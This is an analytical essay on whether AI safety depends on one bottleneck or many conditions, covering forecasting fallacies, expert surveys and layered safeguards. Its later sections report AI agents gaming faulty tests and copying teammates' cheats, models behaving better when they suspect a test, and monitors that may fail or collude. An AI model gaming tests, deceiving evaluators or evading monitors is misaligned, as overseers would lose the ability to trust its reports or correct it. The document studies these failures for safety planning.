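Casper argues that companies give alignment more attention than it deserves, and that progress on it speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous. He does not call alignment useless, and says it is good that nuclear plants rarely fail. Critch (2024) argues more broadly in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field, alignment included, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply its results.

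### Does a long list prove anything?

Anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and put his chance at about 2%. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, those odds implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Few forecasters would have given numbers that high the year before.

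*The multiple stage fallacy*, a discussion of the same forecast, describes two of the mistakes involved. People don't revise their view enough when they imagine the earlier stages going well, even though a candidate who has won four stages is stronger than he first looked. They also forget that other routes may make some stages unnecessary. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If a condition has a 0.8 chance and someone splits it into two parts, the parts should have chances of about 0.9 and 0.89. A cautious forecaster who writes 0.8 for each ends up with 0.64, and further splitting lowers the figure again.

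The same trick can make catastrophe look unlikely or likely. Someone who breaks it into six necessary steps, each with a 60% chance, gets less than 5%, while someone who lists twenty separate ways to fail, each with a 10% chance, gets 88%. The length of a list therefore matters much less than whether a single item's failure would be ruinous even if everything else went well.

Soares anticipated part of this objection. He grants that his conditions are correlated, as in the earlier example of the competent world, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product of the separate chances. He writes that no matter how many problems he adds, his estimate can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

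But he thinks the correlation mostly lowers our chances. Like Yudkowsky, he cites Covid as a reason to doubt that a frightening accident would make everyone act sensibly. The American government banned private tests, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to wear it. His 90% therefore depends much more on one judgement about competence than on the sixteen conditions. If that judgement is right, improving how institutions reason and decide would help with most of the conditions at once, provided such broad work is feasible. But one country's response to one pandemic is weak evidence for such a general judgement, and governments also paid for vaccines that arrived within a year.

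### Can excellence in one area make up for failure in another?

Soares concedes that a good enough technical solution might remove the need for a well-run team or worldwide coordination. Strong enough coordination may also make up for the lack of a technical solution, and MIRI relies on this when it asks governments to halt development. The three-pillars model likewise lets a strong pillar make up for weak ones.

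The reply is that neither effort is likely to go that well, so a safe transition may depend on two mediocre efforts together. Suppose alignment and governance each have a 5% chance of being excellent, a 35% chance of being decent and a 60% chance of being poor, and the transition is safe if either is excellent or both are at least decent. The chance of success is then 22%. Neither condition is strictly necessary, but in more than half of the successful cases neither effort is excellent, so both are needed.

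These numbers also give some support to specialisation. Shifting one percentage point of probability from a "poor" alignment outcome to a "decent" one raises the chance of success by 0.35 percentage points, while shifting one from "decent" to "excellent" raises it by 0.6. The second shift will often be much harder to achieve, but a researcher who can contribute to a complete solution shouldn't be discouraged by weak governance.

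Governance can replace alignment only for as long as the governance lasts. The alignment researcher who replied to Casper argues that either nobody ever builds superintelligence, or people must both develop adequate practices and make sure that everyone relevant follows them. The researcher doubts the first option because "forever is a very long time". A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has only a 36% chance of surviving for fifty years. Such a ban would still give researchers decades to work on alignment, so most people who favour a ban see it more as a complement to alignment work than as a substitute for it.

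### How much depends on alignment being hard

Byrnes shares much of Soares's pessimism but thinks the ruin scenarios Soares describes are less separate than they look. Many of them assume that developers will have to settle for whatever goals they can feasibly instil, that making a system safe will be expensive, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent an AI from plotting a violent takeover. Byrnes admits he had unknowingly made the same assumptions in his own work.

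Several of the conditions on Soares's list matter largely because alignment is hard. If alignment were easy and took few resources, researchers wouldn't need to foresee every lethal problem, managers wouldn't have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and a six-month lead would be as good as a three-year one. Leaks would matter less, because whoever received the technology could align it too. Soares's model therefore supports the claim that alignment is hard in practice much better than the claim that safety has many independent requirements, and a supporter of the single-bottleneck model could accept most of it.

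However, Byrnes thinks a safe transition takes more than solving alignment. He calls a workable plan "necessary but not sufficient", since somebody must carry it out correctly and then deal with other groups that might build a misaligned superintelligence. He also names gradual disempowerment and the balance between attack and defence as dangers that do not depend on how hard alignment is. These dangers and the seizure of power are the strongest part of the case for several conditions, because they remain even if alignment is easy, and perfectly obedient AI may make them worse.

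### What is strictly necessary

There are very few conditions whose failure alone would ruin the outcome. Careful conduct inside companies isn't one of them, because a method that is easy to apply could make up for carelessness. Security and the prevention of misuse aren't either, if defences are strong enough to withstand stolen or abused models. All three still help, sometimes a great deal.

A safe transition has two essential requirements. No misaligned system may become strong enough to overpower everyone else, and the people who direct powerful, obedient systems must remain answerable to the rest of humanity. The only exceptions to the second are if those people happen to be trustworthy or if developers build AI with good values of its own. The first strictly requires alignment only if somebody builds superintelligence. In that case, either every developer must use a working alignment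 method or the world must be able to contain the systems of those who don't.

The table illustrates this structure with invented chances. They are independent, so multiplying them gives a 23% chance of a safe transition.

| Condition | Chance | Points added to overall success by one more point |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting halt to superintelligence | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Those who direct AI remain answerable | 0.6 | 0.38 |
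| Technical alignment | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Every developer complies | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| The world can contain the systems of those who don't | 0.4 | 0.06 |

A point on compliance or containment is worth little here because each can replace the other, and neither matters unless alignment succeeds and a halt fails. A point on keeping those who direct AI accountable is worth slightly more than a point on alignment, even though accountability is twice as likely to succeed, because it is needed with or without a halt. For someone who gives a halt no chance, a point on alignment is worth 0.46, twice as much as a point on accountability.

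## How published arguments and expert priorities have changed

Between 2014 and 2026, many people who have studied the problem moved away from treating alignment as the only bottleneck. Nobody can measure the chances in these models, but this shift is some evidence that alignment is not the only bottleneck, because these people have thought about AI risk for longer than most.

But it is weak evidence that the many-conditions model is true. Nobody has a track record of predicting what happens when machines overtake people. Specialists read each other's essays, so fifty matching opinions may rest on two or three arguments. People who think the danger is small rarely join the field, so surveys of AI safety specialists mostly miss them. Experts' answers also depend on the setting. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, as saying he would tell governments there was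 a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as saying on another occasion that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. If experts changed their minds because of new evidence, we can usually look at that evidence directly.

### From one argument to several

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) divides the early case for worrying about AI into three parts: the danger came from the alignment problem, AI abilities would jump suddenly, and an existential catastrophe was therefore likely. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave the fullest version. In this argument, the sudden jump would give one system a decisive advantage and rule out trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" plausible, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. If abilities grew gradually, people would expect to catch weaker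 systems trying and failing to deceive them.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that misalignment could be dangerous even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If misaligned systems spread through the economy, they argued, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Their argument depends on the gap between AI and people, not the gap between the leading AI and its nearest rival. It is less clear in this version why people wouldn't correct the misalignment while the systems were still weak. One reader of Adamczewski's summary suggested that early faults might be obvious but hard to fix, and that a system could be "aligned enough" for people to keep using it.

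Other writers dropped alignment as well. They warned that people might misuse AI, that it could make war between great powers more likely, or that competition could erode human values. Adamczewski points out that these arguments don't depend on a sudden jump, but also that the harms they describe are rarely existential. The newer arguments were generally less detailed than the ones they replaced. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six serious arguments, any of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest.

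In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power superintelligence would give people, and the easier access to dangerous technologies that would follow, whether or not any system goes rogue. On this view, much alignment work does harm because it speeds up progress towards dangerous abilities. People can also change their priorities without changing their view of the danger, as MIRI did when it turned from research to policy.

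These changes moved the published case towards the many-conditions model by bringing other conditions back into the argument. But six rough arguments are not necessarily stronger than one detailed one.

It may be a bad sign if people keep the same conclusion while their reasons for it change, since they may have been attached to the conclusion all along. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* raised this worry about the field. Ben Garfinkel supported the field's growth, but he told Lempel and colleagues that he would want much better analysis of the classic arguments before urging people to leave other good work for AI safety.

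### New evidence, new people or new emphasis

A participant in the early debates thought the accusation was unfair because early writers had already worried about flaws in human values. They had also wanted a single dominant AI, partly because they feared that competition among several would end badly whatever anyone did. But they hadn't written up these worries as clearly as the danger from a single AI that relentlessly pursues a goal.

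*Disentangling arguments* conceded that the shift might be one of emphasis, but gave two other possible explanations. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds, or the old arguments might have attracted newcomers who disagreed with them and developed their own. The paper described it as unlikely that any one explanation accounted for the whole shift.

A reader of Adamczewski's summary proposed a variation on the point about newcomers. Some people surely thought in 2010 that the main risk from AI was bad people using it, and they might have held that view all along, with the AI safety community only recently beginning to count them as members. The share of members who put alignment first can therefore fall without anyone changing their mind or learning anything. If 80 of a field's 100 members put alignment first, and 400 people join, of whom 160 agree, the share falls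 from 80% to 48%.

The same reader doubted that the old and new arguments are so separate. Countries race partly because they expect a sudden jump in AI capability to reward whoever moves first, so the fear of an arms race, which looks like a newer concern, depends partly on the older argument about sudden jumps.

There is some evidence that individual researchers changed their minds, so the shift in views can't be explained by newcomers alone. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports answers given in August 2020 by 75 of the 135 researchers it contacted at AI safety and governance organisations. Of the 75, 69% said that since their first year in the field they had lowered their estimate of the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.

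However, the question was about relative likelihood. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. If someone gives a sudden takeover a 10% chance and all other AI catastrophes another 10%, the takeover scenario gets half of the total. If this person later raises the other catastrophes to 30%, its share falls to a quarter, even though they still give a sudden takeover a 10% chance. The survey report makes the same point about its 69% figure.

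The median respondent gave a combined 50% to three scenarios involving misaligned AI, so misalignment was still the largest concern, but far from the only one. The other named scenarios were war and deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed widely, and every scenario, including "other", received a probability of 70% or more from at least one person. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

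One reader calculated from these probabilities that improving cooperation was about half as important as solving the hard version of alignment. The survey's authors rejected this calculation in a reply because one field of work can affect several scenarios. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Assigning each scenario to a single field therefore undervalues work that reduces several risks.

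### Who thought alignment was enough?

Most researchers may not have changed their minds about whether solving alignment would guarantee safety. In the comments under Casper's 2025 post on institutions, Steven Byrnes denied that they had ever believed it would. He said that practically every alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races all the time, and asked whom Casper was arguing against.

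Casper answered that he was interested in what people did, not what they said. He thought large parts of the AI safety community acted as though alignment were sufficient, including most people who study how to supervise stronger systems, read a model's inner workings or detect deception.

Byrnes called this circular, because anyone who defines the community as people doing technical work will find that its members do technical work. He noted that in the wider field, MIRI had left technical alignment for governance. He also guessed that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, was pushing about as many people into governance and outreach as into alignment. Another commenter agreed with Casper's broad view but did technical research because they were better at it, and gave almost all their donations to governance.

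That commenter's choice makes sense. If a point of progress on governance is worth two points on alignment, a researcher who could add either three points to alignment or half a point to governance should still work on alignment, because the half point is worth only one point on alignment. People's choice of work is therefore poor evidence of what they think the bottleneck is.

In the same discussion, the commenter who expects much smarter AI to remove most of today's institutional difficulties defended something close to the view that alignment is sufficient. But Byrnes seems right that few leading researchers hold that view in its strong form. Most of them think alignment is necessary, which leaves open whether it is the binding constraint.

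Surveys and interviews give each side some support. Roughly two-thirds of the alignment researchers surveyed for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* seemed to favour pausing or slowing AI development. That is hard to reconcile with believing that technical work alone will be enough, but it is compatible with the single-bottleneck model, because someone might want a pause mainly to give alignment researchers more time.

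Casper can point to *Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with people in the field. When asked about the movement's mistakes, several said it had ignored policy as a route to safety in the past. There was no consensus, though, and others thought campaigning for a pause had been a mistake.

By 2023, even technical specialists wanted the field to recruit more widely. Justen, Base and Li sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts that year, asking which groups the field should do more to reach, and 19 replied. Technical respondents ranked information security experts joint first with promising doctoral students in machine learning, and current policymakers joint third. Governance respondents ranked security experts first and policymakers second. Each group had only eleven people, including three who belonged to both, and Justen and colleagues warn that the sample reflects whom their organisation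 knows. Respondents were also judging which recruits would help most, and people can want more security experts without thinking that security is the main danger.

### Why extinction gets less attention

Longtermists, who give great weight to how their actions affect the very distant future, have funded much of the work on AI risk. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, says that ten years ago longtermists mostly tried to prevent human extinction, but that they now worry more often that a few people will use AI to seize extreme power, which most of them don't expect to cause extinction.

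Hutchinson describes three developments in the world that could justify the change. The first is that alignment looks more promising. Current models can usually work out what a person wants from a short, vague request, whereas ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would not understand human goals. When models do go wrong, their aims are often easy to understand, as when a model cheats to finish a task. More people also work on alignment now, so each additional person may add less.

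AI progress has also been continuous and fairly fast. At this speed, a few people have time to see what they could gain by controlling superintelligence, but governments may not have time to stop them. A sudden jump would leave nobody time to plan a seizure of power, and very slow progress would let governments adapt.

The third development is that American governance is worse than longtermists had expected at this stage. Hutchinson describes the federal government as unusually opposed to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers, which makes it easier for officials or company executives to gain too much control.

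The good news about alignment is the most open to dispute. An AI can understand what people want without caring about it, and Byrnes's argument that today's models behave well largely because they imitate people would apply here too. Even if the news is as good as it looks, under the product rule it doesn't change the value of raising alignment's chance of success by another percentage point, and it makes the same gain for any other condition more valuable. In the earlier four-condition chain, doubling alignment's chance of success would double the value of a gain for any other condition.

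Hutchinson also lists causes that could have changed people's minds without giving them a good reason. The turmoil on OpenAI's board drew attention to the hunger for power inside AI companies. The United States became more divided, so protecting democracy felt more urgent. As AI safety attracted allies who cared less about the distant future, longtermists had an incentive to stress dangers that those allies found plausible. Hutchinson now gives somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but worries that this partly comes from following the general mood.

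William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, replied that AI safety was never really about extinction in the sense that matters to longtermists. If AI took control, he thinks, humans would probably survive, since keeping them alive would take a tiny share of the available resources, and AI would spread to the stars either way. In his view, the question is who guides the future. One commenter disagreed, saying there were strong arguments that a takeover would most likely end in extinction. If MacAskill is right, people can worry less about extinction and still fear misaligned AI as much as before.

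Not all longtermists think the shift has gone far enough. In August, JKM (2026) complained in *Longtermist EA’s Hidden Human Bias* that longtermists still put too much emphasis on human survival.

### What AI safety leaders wanted in February 2026

MacAskill supported his reply to Hutchinson with a survey from the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of the field held in February 2026. Sixteen people ranked nine areas, putting AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned AI that seeks power second. AI's effects on how people reason, coordinate and make decisions tied for third with governance after human-level AI. Biological risk came fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the people who chose to answer were probably not typical.

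The wording of the question matters as much as the sample. MacAskill asked respondents to imagine placing one highly capable person who could work productively on anything, so the question is about marginal value, which depends on how many people already work in each area. Suppose misaligned AI carries a 30% risk of disaster and has 1,000 people working on it, while a human power grab carries a 10% risk and has 20. If each extra person's contribution is proportional to the risk divided by the number of people already there, the next person does about 17 times as much good working on power grabs, even though misalignment is three times as likely to cause disaster. MacAskill guessed that AI safety was getting ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on human power grabs, and saw the new interest partly as a correction of that imbalance.

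The summit's organisers also ran a larger survey, and 59 attendees let them publish their answers. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers "on the current margin", using a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources directed to it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14.

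The negative score came almost entirely from people who expected AI able to do over 90% of today's jobs to arrive after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more on misalignment, so with more attendees who expected such AI soon, the average might have been positive. The summit's attendees were already unusual in how soon they expected it. Half of their best guesses fell between 2031 and 2036, while in a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the estimates for the full automation of work ran from roughly 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys defined the milestone differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

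Attendees could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Because their choices were limited, some attendees may have considered technical research important but left it out because they thought it was already well staffed.

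One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, recommended memos in favour of more work on human takeovers, and then reported that the field's leaders agreed. The critic also thought respondents had read the question in two ways. Some thought it was about which areas should grow, while others assumed a fixed budget, under which some area had to get a negative score. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees had later decided by vote which memos got attention. Both could be right, since attendees who already shared an outlook could have agreed without reading the memos.

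*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites this larger survey to support its claim that extra effort does more good through advocacy than through research. The paper's author admits having a stake in the answer. The survey shows that many of the field's leaders wanted more advocacy, but not that advocacy would work. One attendee gave a reason for advocacy that doesn't depend on how many leaders favor it: if a serious but survivable AI disaster occurs, what governments do next may depend heavily on the ideas and plans already available, so a little groundwork beforehand could have a large effect.

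## Analyses and experiments on layered safeguards

AI developers increasingly plan to use several alignment methods at once, because they doubt any single one will be reliable enough. This suggests a third model, in which the transition is safe as long as the safeguards don't all fail together. No single safeguard is a bottleneck in this model, because another can catch what it misses. A new safeguard's value depends mostly on whether it would fail for the same reasons as the existing ones.

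### Slices with holes

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason compared it to a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a barrier against accidents and each hole is a condition in which that barrier fails, so an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Nuclear power stations, for example, have reliable machinery, instruments that detect faults, and emergency plans. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommended the same approach for AI.

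Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the safety gained by layering techniques depends heavily on how correlated their failures are. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of ten that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, which is ten times as often as the single technique fails.

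Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a small shared weakness makes the first figure far too low. If some condition that defeats all ten layers has a 1% chance of occurring, the overall risk is about 1%, a hundred million times the risk with independent layers. Halving the chance of that condition would halve the risk, but adding an eleventh layer with the same weakness would hardly change it, so a plan with ten layers can still have a single bottleneck.

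For the same reason, adding a mediocre safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a good one. If a developer's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the old one also fails, leaves a 5% risk. Adding one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons leaves a 3% risk. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer the second kind.

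A stack of safeguards may also have fewer layers than it seems to, because two safeguards are closer to a single layer if one exists only when the other succeeds. By contrast, in the Covid example from *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), governments could close borders, households could send one person out for groceries, and individuals could wash their hands. Each measure was available whether or not anyone took the others.

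### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for training or designing safe AI. Three are relatively cheap ways to give a model feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards those they prefer. In a second version, an AI does the rating, guided by written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system in the hope that the stronger system will learn to outperform it.

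In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own.

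For each technique, they asked whether each of seven failure modes would leave a real chance that the technique wouldn't work. They marked each of the 49 combinations as a weakness, not a weakness or unclear, based on published research and argument rather than new experiments. They found 27 weaknesses and three unclear cases.

| Failure mode | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear | Techniques that escape it |
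|---|---|---|---|
| Training for good behaviour carries over dangerously to new situations | 6 | 0 | Scientist AI |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 | Representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | 4 | 0 | Debate, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Narrow training on a bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | 4 | 0 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
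| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 | Human feedback, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| Developers can't or won't pay the safety tax | 2 | 1 | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |

The failure mode shared by the most techniques is dangerous generalisation, in which a system behaves well in situations like those in its training but badly in others. It threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which does not rely on alignment training.

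Unwillingness to pay the safety tax clearly threatens only two techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, but it means a safeguard is never used at all, whereas the other failure modes weaken a safeguard that is in place. If a developer rejects every technique whose cost is high or uncertain, the four in the bottom row remain. Dangerous generalisation could defeat all four, and so could early deception, even if the developer used them together. The three techniques that escape deception are exactly the ones that the developer has rejected.

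Competition, law and company leadership all affect how much a developer will pay for safety, so the technical layers depend partly on institutions. Dung and Mai call political action central to making developers willing to pay more. They also suggest that publicly funded projects could develop the expensive techniques, since such projects face less pressure to keep up with rivals. But public money would not be enough if Scientist AI remained less capable than ordinary models, because companies would still have a reason to use the ordinary ones.

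A cheaper option is to combine debate with representation engineering. Dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode in the table that clearly threatens both. But nobody has shown that developers can build debate into the most capable general models, so the combination is still a research proposal.

These marks are rough, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A mark means only a real chance of failure, so we can't calculate a risk of catastrophe from the table. Their text is also inconsistent with the table in places. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would raise those two counts to five and four. They also left out tests and monitoring, which operate after training and might fail for different reasons.

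### Cheating that spreads between agents

Having many AI agents work on a problem could be a safeguard if one agent's misconduct doesn't spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether it spreads in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests for its code was wrong, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents from cheating to pass the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

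Seven percent of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These figures show how wrong it can be to assume independence. If four agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, all four would cheat on the same task about once in 42,000 tasks. But if the system has accepted one agent's cheat, and each of the other three then has a 94% chance of copying it, all three will copy it about 83% of the time.

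Adding an AI reviewer kept bad work from being accepted but did not stop cheating from spreading. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. An audit that looked only at the reviewer's accuracy would have missed the spread.

In the same experiments, 33% of agents in teams that started with an empty record cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but were not given the sentence. Every agent in a team reads the same instructions, so one badly chosen sentence can make them all more likely to cheat.

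Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after a single cheat appeared in the record without being labeled as accepted or rejected. One warning cut this number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

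The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Teams that mix models from different developers might therefore be safer than teams of copies of one model. But choosing the models from this result alone would be risky, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

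Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour spreading similarly among agents outside the laboratory, but calls the strength of the effect unclear, because the agents that came across the behaviour may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's results are good evidence that safeguards made of similar agents can fail together, but weaker evidence about how often they will in practice.

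### Models that suspect a test

Developers use tests to judge whether alignment training worked, which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. If a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, all of these decisions err toward treating the model as safer than it is. The safety lab Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that it could undermine tests as evidence.

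*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. If it were just as suspicious during ordinary work, it would have no reason to behave well only in tests. The danger comes from models that can tell tests from ordinary work and behave differently as a result, and there is less evidence on whether models do this.

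Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own audits, which use tools for reading a model's internal states. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

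*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), measured the effect directly in a small experiment. In a task that tempts models to cheat, adding one line to say that the task was a test of behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. A developer who saw only the 7% rate would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating in that task about fivefold. The work took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

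Running more tests doesn't solve the problem if a model recognises them all. Five tests that each catch a dangerous model 60% of the time would all miss it only about 1% of the time if they work independently. If there is also an even chance that the model recognises the whole set and behaves perfectly throughout, they would all miss it about half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw no spontaneous attempts by two earlier Claude models to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

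Monitoring should help, because a monitor watches a model doing its actual work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) treats monitoring as one of three parts of oversight, alongside audits before release and investigations after something goes wrong. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

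Tests and monitors are separate layers with different weaknesses, so it is worrying that both are becoming less effective. Greater capability probably contributes to both trends, since a more capable model is better at working out its situation and needs to write down less of its reasoning. If so, both layers will weaken as models become more dangerous.

### From layers to whole plans

Plans, like stacks of safeguards, can depend on shared conditions. Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* that most plans for safe AI are depth-first, meaning that they follow one path and each step needs a further condition to hold. He also wants breadth-first plans. In the simplest version, one action works if condition A holds, another works without A but needs B, and a third works without either but needs C. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, a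 plan that needs all three succeeds 12.5% of the time, while a plan that needs any one of them succeeds 87.5% of the time.

Dickens's main example of a depth-first plan is Google DeepMind's, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). He calls it the best plan he knows of from any leading AI company, but he lists eight conditions it needs, not all of which match the paper, and says there are many more.

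| Condition in Dickens's list | What the paper relies on |
|---|---|
| AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps | No large jumps, but no limit on speed in calendar time |
| There is time to devise countermeasures | Partly, though it favours methods that developers can apply quickly |
| Somebody can tell what level of ability is dangerous | Yes, because thresholds trigger the safeguards against misuse |
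| Tests can reveal dangerous abilities | Yes, for the same reason |
| The AI that helps is aligned, easy to catch if it isn't, or safe to use anyway | Yes, because AI helps people oversee stronger AI |
| Google devotes enough computing power to alignment research | Only if AI takes over much of that research |
| An AI able to solve alignment is not itself a threat | Only if AI takes over much of that research |
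| AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | Only if AI takes over much of that research |

The last three conditions are the doubtful ones. Dickens writes that the plan requires using AI to bootstrap alignment, but Shah and colleagues describe automated research as a way to speed up their work, not as its main aim. But they expect to rely on it more if progress accelerates, so these conditions could matter later. Shah and colleagues also leave the new risks from superintelligence to future work and call their approach a research agenda, so judging the approach as a complete path to aligned superintelligence is a little unfair.

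Dickens's list leaves out a condition that Shah and colleagues themselves stress, which is that other developers also apply safeguards against misuse. They write that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical work, and that if only one developer applies safeguards, an attacker can use a less secure system. Suppose each condition on Dickens's list has an independent 90% chance of holding. The first five all hold 59% of the time, and adding the three doubtful ones lowers this to 43%. Adding only the missing condition instead, with a 50% chance, lowers it to 30%. In this example, the missing condition therefore matters more than the three doubtful ones combined. Dickens acknowledges in a footnote that the aim is to maximize the chance that all of a plan's conditions hold, which is not quite the same as having the fewest conditions.

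Dickens thinks breadth matters most at the start of a plan, where a wrong assumption would undermine the rest of the plan. *On Google's Safety Plan*, a commentary on the same paper, gives a good example. It accepts that Google should plan mainly for gradual progress, but calls for a separate plan in case an experiment produces a huge jump. That plan would settle beforehand who may raise the alarm and what happens then. It would be much less detailed than the main plan, but would still work if the assumption of gradual progress proved false.

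### Real and apparent alternatives

A new route to safety is a real alternative to the old one only if it still works when the old one has failed, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive, any one of which is enough: technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people can detect and disable systems whose goals would. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is 6.25%.

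Grossi, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, pointed out that people will probably use AI to oversee powerful AI. Suppose half of oversight's chance of success comes from methods that need an aligned AI. Those methods are useless if alignment has already failed, so oversight's chance of success drops from 50% to 25% and the risk of destruction rises to about 9.4%. The formula that Cappelen and colleagues use is still correct, because it uses the chance of each success given the earlier failures. It would be a mistake to put in the chance that oversight would work in general.

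Google DeepMind's first line of defence is to train an aligned model, and its second is to limit the damage if the model turns out to be misaligned. Strict limits on what a system can access don't require any AI to be trustworthy, so they provide real redundancy. AI monitors provide less, because whatever went wrong in training the model may also have gone wrong in training the monitor. Shah and colleagues therefore want any safety argument based on monitoring to hold even if the monitors are misaligned and deliberately fail to report problems.

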